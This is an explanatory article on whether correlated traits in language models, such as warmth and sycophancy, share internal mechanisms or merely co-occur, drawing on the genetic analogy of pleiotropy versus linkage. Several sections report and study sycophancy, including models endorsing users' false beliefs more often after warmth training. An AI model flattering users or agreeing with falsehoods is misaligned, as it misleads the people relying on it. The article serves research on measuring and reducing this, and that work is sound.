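# Shared mechanisms versus co-occurrence as sources of correlated AI traits

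## What does it mean for two traits of an AI model to be correlated?

Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, refuse more requests than others, some sound warmer, and some agree more readily with a user who is wrong. Developers can train these tendencies up or down, but changing one often changes another. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that five models made more factual errors and endorsed users' false beliefs more often after they were trained to write more warmly. Researchers call the second tendency sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true.

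A correlation between warmth and sycophancy is compatible with four explanations. Something inside the model may produce both traits. The warm training examples may also have contained a lot of agreement. A sympathetic opening may itself lead the model to agree. Or the scoring procedure may give friendly answers high marks on both traits, so that the two scores don't measure different things. A developer who wants the warmth without the sycophancy needs to find out which of these apply, because the sensible next step depends on the answer.

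### How developers make a language model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word better. This produces a base model, which can continue text such as a recipe, a quarrel or a medical note, but which the developer has not yet trained to behave like an assistant.

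That happens in post-training. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI says it starts with a base model and trains it further in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. (Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.) The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal can come from human ratings, another model that predicts human ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to using more computing power when the model runs.

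During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A release is the version that reaches users, who may receive a dozen unrelated changes at once. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one updated model.

While a model runs, its weights stay fixed, but each layer of the network computes a fresh list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are the activations. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Researchers can find a direction for a behavior by subtraction. They average the activations over answers that show the behavior, average them over answers that do not, and take the difference:

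v = mean(h | behavior present) − mean(h | behavior absent)

where h stands for the activations at some layer. Replacing h with h + αv during a run, for some chosen strength α, pushes the model toward the behavior if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. This is steering. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used such directions to compare two behaviors that usually share a name, agreeing with a user who is wrong and praising the user. The two had distinct directions, and steering could raise or lower either one without affecting the other. So one everyday word can cover two traits with separate machinery, which is a reason to define traits narrowly.

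### Traits as measured rates

Here, a trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behavior, such as how often it endorses a false belief the user has just stated. Calling this a trait doesn't imply that the model has an inner personality. Measuring a trait requires a fixed set of prompts (the messages the model answers) and a fixed way of scoring the answers.

Answers to factual questions can be scored against an answer key. To score something like flattery, researchers usually ask a second model, known as a judge. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, which receives a description of sycophancy and returns a number from 0 to 100. An easier method is to give the model a personality questionnaire, but the results are only weakly related to behavior. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026)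 compared questionnaire results with behavior for 80 models working as agents, that is, carrying out tasks over many steps. Self-reported extraversion correlated at only 0.07 with how energetically the models wrote.

In the same work, only about a quarter of the countable features qualified as traits. Zhao and colleagues started with 318 candidate features of the models' actions and wording. To qualify, a feature had to recur when the same model repeated the same kind of task, hold up across different tasks, and differ between models. The first test left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79.

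### Correlation depends on what is compared

A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other, negative when high values tend to go with low ones, and near zero when there is no straight-line relation. Computing it requires a set of cases. For AI traits, natural choices include many models, many checkpoints from a single training run, or many prompts given to a single model.

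These can give different answers. The table holds invented figures for three models from three companies, each at three checkpoints. The first number in each cell is a warmth score out of 100, and the second is the share of sycophantic answers.

| Model | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 11% | 30 / 9% | 40 / 11% | 30 / 10.3% |
| B | 40 / 21% | 50 / 19% | 60 / 21% | 50 / 20.3% |
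| C | 60 / 31% | 70 / 29% | 80 / 31% | 70 / 30.3% |

The correlation between warmth and sycophancy is +1 across the three averages but exactly zero within each training run. In company A's run, warmth rose from 20 to 40 and sycophancy ended where it began. Yet someone who pooled all nine checkpoints would get a correlation of 0.89 and might warn company A that a 20-point increase in warmth will raise sycophancy by 8 points.

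The relation can even change sign. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* borrows an example from typing, where fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, yet any one person who speeds up makes more. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation in which complete reversals occurred in 1.67% of randomly generated tables, so they are uncommon but not extremely rare. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a case in machine learning. It tested whether a measure of similarity between two languages inside a model predicts how well a skill learned in one carries over to the other. The correlation was −0.18 when three models were pooled, but between +0.37 and +0.60 within each model. The sign flipped because the model with the highest average similarity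 score was the worst at the task.

Release date can also confound comparisons across models. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models state their plans more often (r = 0.42 with release date) and use cooperative wording such as "we", "please" and "thanks" less often (r = −0.68). These two traits would correlate with each other at about 0.42 × −0.68, or −0.29, even if release date were the only thing connecting them.

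Prompts matter just as much. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, sycophancy on a five-point scale averaged 3.27 for prompts that sought praise and 1.72 for unethical proposals. The audit reports that sycophancy scores correlate at 0.40 with truthfulness scores and at 0.36 with refusal scores, and it interprets these correlations as failures clustering. That interpretation may well be right, but the audit covers several models and seven kinds of prompt, so some of the clustering could come from weak models or from prompts that are hard in every respect.

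Developers care about whether two traits are coupled, meaning that training or steering a model toward one also changes the other. In the invented table, warmth and sycophancy correlate across models, but nothing in the three runs suggests that they are coupled. Even a correlation across checkpoints would not prove coupling, because traits that change during the same training run tend to correlate anyway. Detecting a coupling requires intervening on one trait and measuring the other.

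### What can make two traits correlate

One possibility is that the traits share a mechanism, meaning that a single component or direction inside the model causally affects both, much as one gene can have two effects (pleiotropy). The natural test is to change the component and score each trait separately. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) does this in models of the Qwen3.5 family. It finds one internal feature by contrasting sycophantic and independent answers to the same request, alters it, and scores sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests separately. But harmful requests are one of the seven kinds of request used in the contrast, and compliance with them counts as the sycophantic answer, so some effect on refusal may be built into the feature.

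The traits may also have separate causes that came in the same data, checkpoint or release. This is co-occurrence, and it resembles genetic linkage, in which two genes tend to be inherited together. OpenAI's combined updates could easily produce it if one adjustment made the model chattier, another made it refuse less, and both reached users on the same day.

Co-occurrence in the training data can give rise to a shared mechanism, so the two causes are not fully separate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they found may come from people's own conversations, which often set warmth against honesty, or from human raters, who may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Both explanations concern the training data, but neither settles what the model learned from it, which is what matters once the model is finished. It could have learned two habits, sounding kind and agreeing, or a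 single one, something like "keep the user happy", that produces both.

A third possibility is that one trait causes the other, as when sycophancy causes factual errors. A model that endorses a user's false belief has given a wrong answer, so anything that raises sycophancy will raise the error rate on questions where the user states a false belief, even if the two traits share no component. This is easy to check, because the extra errors should disappear on questions where the user states no belief.

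Finally, the correlation may come from the measurement, which is a serious worry for AI traits. A judge model that responds to tone will score a friendly answer high on both warmth and sycophancy, whatever the answer says. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether judges rated an answer as safer when an apology was added to the start and nothing else changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites the result as showing that such surface features can flip safety preferences by up to 98%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a predictor with access only to the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Coin flips would match about half the labels in an even two-way choice, so the lower end of that range is not very alarming, but the upper end, which includes human votes,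 is harder to dismiss.

Judges also blur criteria that are supposed to be distinct. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judge models scored answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and the scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a good answer is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove that part and isolate the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each separate score. On matched essays, none of its judge models showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two trained human raters, so switching to human raters would not eliminate the problem.

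When the definitions of two traits overlap, their scores can be correlated even if the judge applies the definitions perfectly. The scoring instructions in *Character as a Latent Variable* define sycophancy as a combination of excessive agreement, praise and validation, although Vennemeyer and colleagues could change agreement and praise independently. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated responses written at seven levels of sycophancy. Overt flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level on a scale from 0 to 4, while conformity with the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. A sycophancy score based on such responses would mostly measure flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy were associated with their ratings of its empathy and agreeableness. A warmer model could therefore score as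 more sycophantic on such a scale without endorsing any more false beliefs.

Questionnaires have a flaw that one can write down exactly. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, model a response x to a questionnaire item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is a bias toward one end of the scale whatever the question. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item ("I worry about things") and −1 for a reversed one ("I keep my cool"). The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so the covariance between a respondent's average on ordinary items and on reversed items is var(b) − var(θ), which is negative when the trait varies more than the bias. The correlation between the two averages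 was between −0.69 and −0.82 for all five personality dimensions among about 21,000 people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 among 56 language models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

If two unrelated traits are both measured using only ordinary items, where agreeing raises the score, the same bias b can enter both scores. If b is independent of the traits, the covariance between the scores is var(b), which is positive. The traits then appear to go together because some models lean toward "agree" and others toward "disagree". This problem affects questionnaires but not counts of actual behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the judge's version of it by measuring warmth with a statistical measure of wording and error with questions that have known answers.

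### Why the cause matters

The cause of a correlation affects whether it will persist in the next model. A correlation that came from one release's particular mix of adjustments can disappear when the mix changes, possibly without anyone intending it. One that comes from a shared mechanism is more likely to return, provided the next model learns the same mechanism, which is plausible but not guaranteed if the developer trains it on similar text. Correlations from co-occurrence can also persist. If warmth and agreement occur together in the human writing that every company trains on, every company's next model will be trained on the same pairing.

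The source of the correlation also determines how hard the traits are to separate. If separate causes were bundled together, the developer can rewrite the training examples or leave out one adjustment, which is mostly work on data. If one trait causes the other, the developer can intervene on the step between them, for example by training the model to correct false beliefs kindly. A shared mechanism is harder to deal with because any change to the common component affects both traits, so the developer must either find another way to produce the wanted trait or accept less of it. If the correlation comes from the measurement, there is nothing in the model to separate, and trying can do harm. For example, if a judge's sycophancy scores are sensitive to tone, a developer who penalizes the model for high scores will get a colder model that scores better but endorses as many false beliefs as before.

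## How do geneticists tell one gene with two effects from two genes inherited together?

Plant and animal breeders have much the same problem as AI developers. Selecting for one trait often changes another, and the remedy depends on why the traits are correlated. Schulthess, Reif and colleagues studied wheat yield alongside traits such as plant height and grain weight (*The roles of pleiotropy and close linkage as revealed by association mapping*, 2017). They note that if an unwanted correlation comes from separate genes that lie close together, breeders have to break it through recombination, the reshuffling of gene variants between generations. Recombination won't help if a single gene affects both traits.

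### One gene with two effects

A gene or mutation that affects two or more traits is pleiotropic. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) gives the example of mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, which is primarily a lung disease, and also cause male infertility. Gregor Mendel saw that pea plants with brown seed coats also had violet flowers, and thought that a single factor controlled both traits.

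Some pleiotropic genes act on each trait separately. Certain mutations in the human gene CryAB are associated with both cataracts and a disease of the heart muscle, because the gene is active in the eye and the heart and has apparently unrelated functions there. Other genes affect one trait, which in turn affects another, and this is called mediated pleiotropy. *What is genetic correlation?* (Pickrell and Coop, 2016) uses LDL cholesterol and heart disease as the classic case. Gene variants that raise cholesterol also raise the risk of heart disease, because cholesterol contributes to the disease. A drug or diet that lowers cholesterol should therefore lower the risk too, which would not follow if the genes acted on the two separately.

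Researchers can test whether a mutation affects one trait through another by holding the intermediate trait constant. Zhang imagines a mutation that makes high blood pressure more likely and also shortens life. If carriers and non-carriers with similar blood pressure live equally long, the mutation shortens life only through blood pressure. If the difference in life span is as large as it was before matching for blood pressure, the mutation shortens life only by other routes. If the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear, the mutation shortens life partly through blood pressure and partly by other routes. The comparison can mislead when something else, such as diet, affects both blood pressure and life span.

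Estimates of how many traits a gene affects depend on what researchers count as a trait. A tree's height and twice its height are not two traits, but it is less clear whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms are. In practice, Zhang says, researchers count each measurement as a separate trait unless two correlate perfectly. Counted this way, most genes affect few traits. Deleting a yeast gene changed a median of 7 out of 279 features of cell shape, and the effects of yeast genes cluster in modules of related traits. Some theorists assume that every mutation affects every trait at least slightly. Zhang objects that nobody could refute this, since any missing effect might be too small to detect.

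### Two genes that travel together

Animals and plants usually carry their chromosomes, the long DNA molecules that hold the genes, in pairs, with one of each pair from each parent. When an individual makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes in a pair swap segments. Genes far apart on a chromosome, or on different chromosomes, end up in a new combination about half the time, while genes close together rarely do. The recombination rate r (here not a correlation coefficient) is the probability that an egg or sperm carries a new combination of two genes. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and two genes are linked if their r is below 0.5.

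Linkage disequilibrium is a different thing, despite the name. It is a statistical association between variants of two genes in a population, and it can exist with or without linkage. For variant A of one gene and variant B of another, geneticists measure it as

D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B)

where p(A) and p(B) are the shares of eggs and sperm that carry each variant, and p(AB) is the share that carry both. D is zero when the variants are independent. If half of the eggs and sperm carry A, half carry B, and the two always occur together, then D = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the largest possible value.

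Random mating wears this association down at a predictable speed. With probability 1 − r, an egg or sperm keeps the old combination, and the chance that this combination is AB is p(AB). With probability r, it takes the two variants from different parental chromosomes, and the chance of getting both A and B is then only p(A)p(B). So in the next generation

p′(AB) = (1 − r)p(AB) + r p(A)p(B)

Subtracting p(A)p(B) from both sides shows that D shrinks by a factor of 1 − r in each generation, as long as the variants themselves don't become more or less common. After t generations

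D(t) = D(0)(1 − r)^t

If D starts at 0.25, after five generations it falls to about 0.008 for unlinked genes (r = 0.5) but only to about 0.238 for closely linked genes (r = 0.01). The table shows the share of the original association that remains.

| Recombination rate | 5 generations | 9 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 3.1% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 39% | 0.003% |
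| 0.01 | 95% | 91% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 90% |

If A raises one trait and B raises another, individuals high in the first trait will tend to be high in the second as long as D is positive, although neither gene affects both traits. A correlation from pleiotropy doesn't decay this way, because one gene causes both effects and recombination can't separate them.

### Selecting on one trait and changing another

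The genetic correlation between two traits, r_g, is the correlation between their heritable parts. For each individual, a geneticist adds up the effects of all its gene variants on trait X, does the same for trait Y, and correlates the two totals across the population. Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium both contribute to it. If a breeder then selects parents on X alone, the average of Y in the next generation changes by

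CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_g × σ_Y

CR is the correlated response, and the selection intensity i is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average on X, in standard deviations. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from the added-up effects of genes. h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

Suppose a breeder selects plants only for height and keeps the tallest 20%, which makes i about 1.4. Heritability is 0.64 for height and 0.25 for seed weight, so h_X = 0.8 and h_Y = 0.5. The genetic correlation is 0.5, and seed weight has a standard deviation of 10 milligrams. Seed weight then rises by 1.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.8 milligrams in one generation.

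The formula includes the size of the genetic correlation but not its cause. Tall parents pass on, on average, half of the seed-weight variants they carry, however they came to carry them. The cause matters if the breeder first lets the plants mate at random for several generations. After five such generations, selecting for height would still add 2.8 milligrams if the correlation came from pleiotropy. If it came from two unlinked genes, one for each trait, the genetic correlation would have shrunk along with D, and the same selection would add only about 0.09 milligrams. With closely linked genes (r = 0.01), it would add 2.7 milligrams, which a breeder would struggle to tell from the result of pleiotropy.

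### Letting the population mate at random

Jeffrey Conner of Michigan State University used this kind of waiting as an experiment on wild radish, which must cross with other plants to reproduce, so every generation combines chromosomes from two parents. Weitzman (2002) reports in *Radish correlations and constraints* that Conner studied six traits in a natural population, let the plants mate at random for nine generations, and found no significant change in the genetic correlations between the floral traits. Weitzman takes this to imply pleiotropy.

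Nine generations are enough to rule out loose linkage between two genes, but not very tight linkage. An association between unlinked genes would have almost disappeared, and one between genes with a recombination rate (r) of 0.1 would have lost more than half its strength. But at r = 0.01, a correlation of 0.85 would only have fallen to about 0.78, and at r = 0.001 it would hardly have changed. *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum* reports a correlation of 0.85 between the length of the flower tube and the length of the filaments, the stalks that hold up the pollen, and cautiously attributes it to "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage".

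Pleiotropy doesn't always prevent two traits from evolving separately, as the same radishes show. According to *Rapid independent trait evolution despite a strong pleiotropic genetic correlation* (2011), artificial selection quickly pushed filament and tube length in opposite directions, and the gap between them grew by as much as six standard deviations in nine generations. The genetic correlation of 0.85 slowed this change but still left some variation to select on. If the two traits have equal genetic variance V, the difference between them has a variance of 2V(1 − 0.85), or 0.3V, compared with 2V for uncorrelated traits. Selection therefore had 15% as much variance to act on as it would have had without the correlation.

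The amount of recombination sometimes varies naturally. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, used water fleas, which can reproduce with or without sex, from four lakes that differ in how often the fleas reproduce sexually. They picked the largest and smallest clones from each lake and measured which other traits differed between them. The frequency of sex should make no difference to correlations caused by pleiotropy, but should weaken those caused by chance linkage. For several traits, including adult growth and reproductive output, the correlations were instead stronger where sex was more common. Dudycha and colleagues attribute this to selection. When a combination of traits helps the animals survive, sex keeps producing new clones with it, and the best of them multiply without sex. Traits affected by separate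 genes can therefore stay correlated despite frequent recombination if selection keeps restoring the correlation.

### Why mapping mistakes neighbors for a single gene

Geneticists usually don't know in advance which genes affect a trait, so they look for them with markers, which are known points on the chromosomes where individuals differ. They test whether individuals with different versions of a marker also differ in the trait. A marker can be associated with the trait without affecting it, if the marker is in linkage disequilibrium with a variant that does affect it.

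Two neighboring genes can look like one gene with two effects. If one affects height and the other affects yield, a marker between them can be associated with both traits. Zhang calls this statistical pleiotropy, which may or may not be biological pleiotropy. It is more common when markers are sparse, because each marker then represents a longer stretch of chromosome containing more genes. The way researchers assign markers to genes can add to the confusion. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, criticize a survey of 14,459 genes that classed 44% as pleiotropic. The survey assigned each variant to the nearest gene, or to both genes if the variant lay between two.

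Fine mapping reduces the problem by using more markers and populations with more past recombination, in which shorter stretches of chromosome have stayed together. Two genes that mapped to the same broad region may then map to separate narrow ones. But Uleberg and Meuwissen (2011) point out in *The complete linkage disequilibrium test* that a variant that always occurs together with the causal one is genetically indistinguishable from it. More data of the same kind won't separate two such variants.

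Researchers can avoid this difficulty by deleting or altering one gene, leaving its neighbors alone, and measuring many traits. Zhang prefers such experiments for estimating biological pleiotropy because the effects measured are causal. These experiments are also the closest model for experiments on neural networks. They can still miss small effects, or effects on traits that nobody measured.

### Testing one gene against two

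When experiments on the gene are impractical, a statistical test can ask whether one position on the chromosome explains both traits as well as two positions do. Boehm, Chesler and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Pleiotropy vs. Separate QTL in Multiparental Populations*, compute

LOD = log10[ max L(λ1, λ2) / max L(λ, λ) ]

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under a model. The numerator allows the gene for each trait to have its own position, λ1 or λ2, while the denominator requires both traits to share one position, λ. The two-position model is more flexible and always fits at least as well, so a positive score alone doesn't show that there are two genes. Boehm and colleagues therefore simulate many datasets in which one gene affects both traits, and check how often these give a score at least as high as the one from the real data.

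In simulations by Boehm and colleagues, the test wrongly reported two genes in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. It was good at finding two genes only when their effects were large and they lay more than one centimorgan apart, a distance at which r is about 0.01. They also tried the test on 261 mice. Pain tolerance and anxiety both mapped to the same region of chromosome 8, with the best positions about three centimorgans apart. The score was 1.2, so the data were about 16 times as likely under the two-gene model as under the one-gene model. But 11% of the simulated one-gene datasets scored at least as high, which makes this weak evidence for two genes. However, the variants that affected anxiety came from different ancestral strains than the variants that affected pain tolerance, which is hard to explain with a single gene that has two versions.

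The CLIP test (for Close Linkage versus Pleiotropism), which David and colleagues introduced in *CLIP Test*, compares the apparent effects of nearby markers on the two traits. If a single variant affects both traits, the two patterns of effects should be similar, because every marker reflects the same variant. The test rejects pleiotropy when the squared correlation between the two sets of effects falls too far below the minimum that pleiotropy allows, as *Genome wide association analysis on semen volume and milk yield* explains in applying it to dairy goats. In simulations, the test detected closely linked genes 68% of the time, compared with 43% for the older method of checking whether the confidence intervals for the two positions overlap. Both methods wrongly rejected pleiotropy in 4% of cases.

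These error rates make CLIP more reliable when it rejects pleiotropy than when it does not. If half of the regions in a study contain one pleiotropic gene and the other half contain two linked genes, CLIP's rejections are right about 94% of the time, but 25% of the regions where it does not reject pleiotropy still contain two genes. With the older method, 37% do. A finding of pleiotropy from such a test therefore often means only that the test did not detect two separate genes. In simulations based on their wheat varieties, Schulthess and colleagues found that the ability to tell close linkage from pleiotropy depended on how common the variants were, how large their effects were and how far apart they lay. They interpreted their shared regions mainly as pleiotropy, partly because they could seldom show anything else.

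### Two inseparable genes are still not one gene

One might expect two genes that never recombine to behave exactly like a single pleiotropic gene. An influential model by the theorist Lande treated the two cases as nearly equivalent. Chebib and Guillaume checked this by simulating populations of 5,000 individuals for 50,000 generations. In some populations, 120 pleiotropic genes controlled two traits. In others, 120 pairs of genes did, with one gene in each pair for each trait and, in the strictest version, no recombination within a pair. Selection favored individuals whose two traits matched, with a strength ρ of 0.9. Lande's equations predict a genetic correlation of

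r_g = ρ / (1 + √(1 − ρ²))

which comes to about 0.63 in both cases.

When mutations were rare (one per 100,000 copies of a gene in each generation) and had large effects, the pleiotropic genes reached a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.03 for the fully linked pairs. Recombination can't explain the gap, because fully linked genes don't recombine. The gap arises because a single mutation in a pleiotropic gene can move both traits, and selection keeps the mutations that move them in matching directions. A mutation in a linked pair moves only one trait, so a matching combination requires a second mutation in the partner gene. If mutations occur at rate μ, the chance of getting both at once is μ² instead of μ. When mutations were a hundred times as frequent, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.68 for the pleiotropic genes and 0.64 for the linked pairs.

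Chebib and Guillaume consider the low mutation rate more realistic, and conclude that a strong, lasting genetic correlation is more likely to come from pleiotropy than from tight linkage. This slightly favors pleiotropy in the radish, where random mating could not rule out very tight linkage. But the conclusion depends on how the genes are arranged. When the simulated pairs were close together on one chromosome, selection could build associations between pairs as well as within them, and the correlation rose even with rare mutations. Lotterhos (2019), reviewing an earlier version of the work in *Understanding the effects of linkage and pleiotropy on evolutionary adaptation*, called its assumptions about the genes' arrangement restrictive, since every pair had the same fixed recombination rate.

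Chebib and Guillaume also used their simulations, where the traits each variant affects are known, to measure how often mapping goes wrong. They analyzed each trait separately in samples of 1,000 individuals. Between 6.5% and 18.5% of variants that affected only one trait appeared to affect both, depending on the mutation rate and the size of the effects. In the pleiotropic populations, the same procedure missed between 58% and 82% of the variants that affected both. Larger samples reduced the misses but increased the false positives, so a count of pleiotropic genes can be too high or too low.

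### Correlations that come from the choice of mates

Unlinked genes lose their association within a few generations only if mating is random, and people don't choose partners at random. In a hypothetical example from Pickrell and Coop, taller people tend to marry people of higher socioeconomic status. Their children inherit variants for height from one parent and variants that favor status from the other, so the two kinds of variant become associated even on different chromosomes. Pickrell and Coop also simulated two traits, each with its own 100 unlinked genes, and a correlation of 0.3 between one partner's first trait and the other's second. After one generation, the genes for the first trait appeared to affect the second.

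Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated this process for two traits with no shared genetic effects and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. The genetic correlation between the traits rose to 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three. These correlations were real in the sense that people with high genetic scores on one trait tended to have high scores on the other. But a standard method for estimating how much the genes' effects overlap gave 0.21 after one generation and 0.44 after three, when the correct value was zero.

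Border and colleagues then studied real couples in Britain and Denmark. Across many pairs of traits, the correlation between partners accounted for 74% of the variation in published estimates of genetic correlation. This doesn't show that mating causes the genetic correlations, because if two traits share genes, choosing partners on either one would also make the traits correlate between partners. So they simulated how much correlation the observed mating patterns would produce if the traits shared no genes. For six psychiatric disorders, five generations of such mating produced on average 29% of the published estimates. The share was 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia, and 21% for anxiety disorders and major depression. For schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, the published correlation was much too large for mating to explain.

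*Assortative Mating and Linkage Disequilibrium* finds that assortative mating creates only a small association between any two genes unless people choose partners very selectively, but that this effect doesn't depend on the recombination rate and can add up over many genes. Recombination doesn't eliminate these associations while the mating pattern lasts. According to *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, the population settles into a balance in which mating creates associations as fast as recombination destroys them.

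Similarity between partners is an imperfect guide to how closely their genes match. *Parental haplotype reconstruction in up to 440,209 UK and Estonian individuals* found that partners' vitamin D levels correlated at 0.50 with almost no genetic matching, probably because couples share a diet and a way of life. For education, the genetic matching was stronger than the similarity in partners' schooling would suggest.

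Comparisons within families can avoid the problem. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a chromosome at random, independently of which copies of other chromosomes it inherits. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) used this randomness by accounting for the parents' genes when estimating the effect of the child's. They found evidence that mating patterns had led earlier work to overestimate shared genetic effects for 22 pairs of traits. The method can't separate the effects of variants that are close together, because children inherit long stretches of a chromosome whole, so the estimated effect of a variant still includes the effects of correlated variants on the same chromosome.

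## Which experiments would tell the two causes apart in a neural network?

In simulated populations, geneticists can separate pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium exactly. For example, do O and Whitlock (2023), in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, randomly reassigned gene variants among 1,000 simulated individuals. This destroyed the associations between variants of different genes but left each variant's effects unchanged, so any remaining covariance between traits had to come from pleiotropy. Researchers can't do quite the same to a language model, but they can retrain it on different data or change its activations while it runs.

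### What corresponds to a gene, and to recombination

The closest counterpart of a gene is a direction in the model's activations, or a component such as a single neuron. If pushing the activations along one direction changes both warmth and sycophancy, that direction resembles a pleiotropic gene. If each trait has its own direction, and training strengthened both because the examples were both warm and agreeable, the two directions resemble linked genes. The counterpart of recombination is to train one copy of the model on examples that are warm but not agreeable, and another on examples that are agreeable but not warm.

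The comparison with genes is limited because genes are distinct stretches of DNA, while directions can overlap to any degree, so whether two traits share a direction is a matter of degree. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that directions for related meanings overlap systematically, which would help explain why steering one feature often changes others. If u and v are directions of length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, adding αu to the activations also moves them by αc along v. At c = 0.3, a push of 10 along the warmth direction is also a push of 3 along the sycophancy direction.

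Networks also have no equivalent of the genetic reshuffling that makes linkage disequilibrium decay under random mating. A trained model stays the same until someone retrains it. Retraining isn't really a reshuffle either, because a model trained on unmixed examples may learn different directions from the model trained on the mixture. If warmth training alone leaves sycophancy unchanged, the coupling depended on the mixed data, but the model trained on the mixture could still have a single direction for both traits.

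That can happen because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors, can turn co-occurring data into shared structure. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show this in autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. The input was a list of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. The network has a direction w_i for each word and reconstructs the word's presence as

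f̂_i = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

where f_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, the sum runs over all other words j, b_i is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is interference. For unrelated words it is noise, and the network does best to keep their directions apart. But a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so overlapping directions make the interference useful.

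Overlap also allows smaller weights. With overlap, the sum of the squared weights can be as low as the number of compressed dimensions, while keeping all the words apart requires a sum of about the number of words. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words when they compressed the list into 200 numbers. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers and came back when training penalized large weights. Words in a passage are much simpler than traits like warmth, so this shows only that such merging is possible. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Behavioral Couplings* that co-occurring descriptions can create a coupling in language models. They trained models on documents about a character with two unrelated behaviors, then fine-tuned the models on one of the two, and the other behavior appeared as well.

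### What sustains a coupling now, and how it arose

Explaining the cause therefore means explaining both what sustains the coupling in the finished model and how it arose. If a model learned a single habit from data that paired warmth with agreement, a shared mechanism now sustains the coupling, but co-occurrence in the data produced it.

The same complication arises in biology, where demands that merely coincide can produce genes that affect several traits. In do O and Whitlock's simulations, the best values for four traits changed over time. When these values changed together in sexual populations, the traits' genetic covariance became about 16 times as large as when they changed independently. Most of this covariance came from pleiotropy (single genes affecting several traits), even though the genes recombined freely.

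Researchers can change a finished model's activations to test what keeps two traits correlated, or change the training data to test how the correlation arose. A developer repairing an existing model mostly needs the activation experiments, and one preparing the next model's data needs the training-data experiments.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers too often explain a finished network without looking at its history. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class, such as cats. Networks do better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look essential. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis at several checkpoints, since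 a structure and the behavior it produces should appear at about the same time. This takes little work and is worth doing, but matching timing is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because two traits with separate causes in the same data will also appear at about the same time.

### Training on one trait at a time

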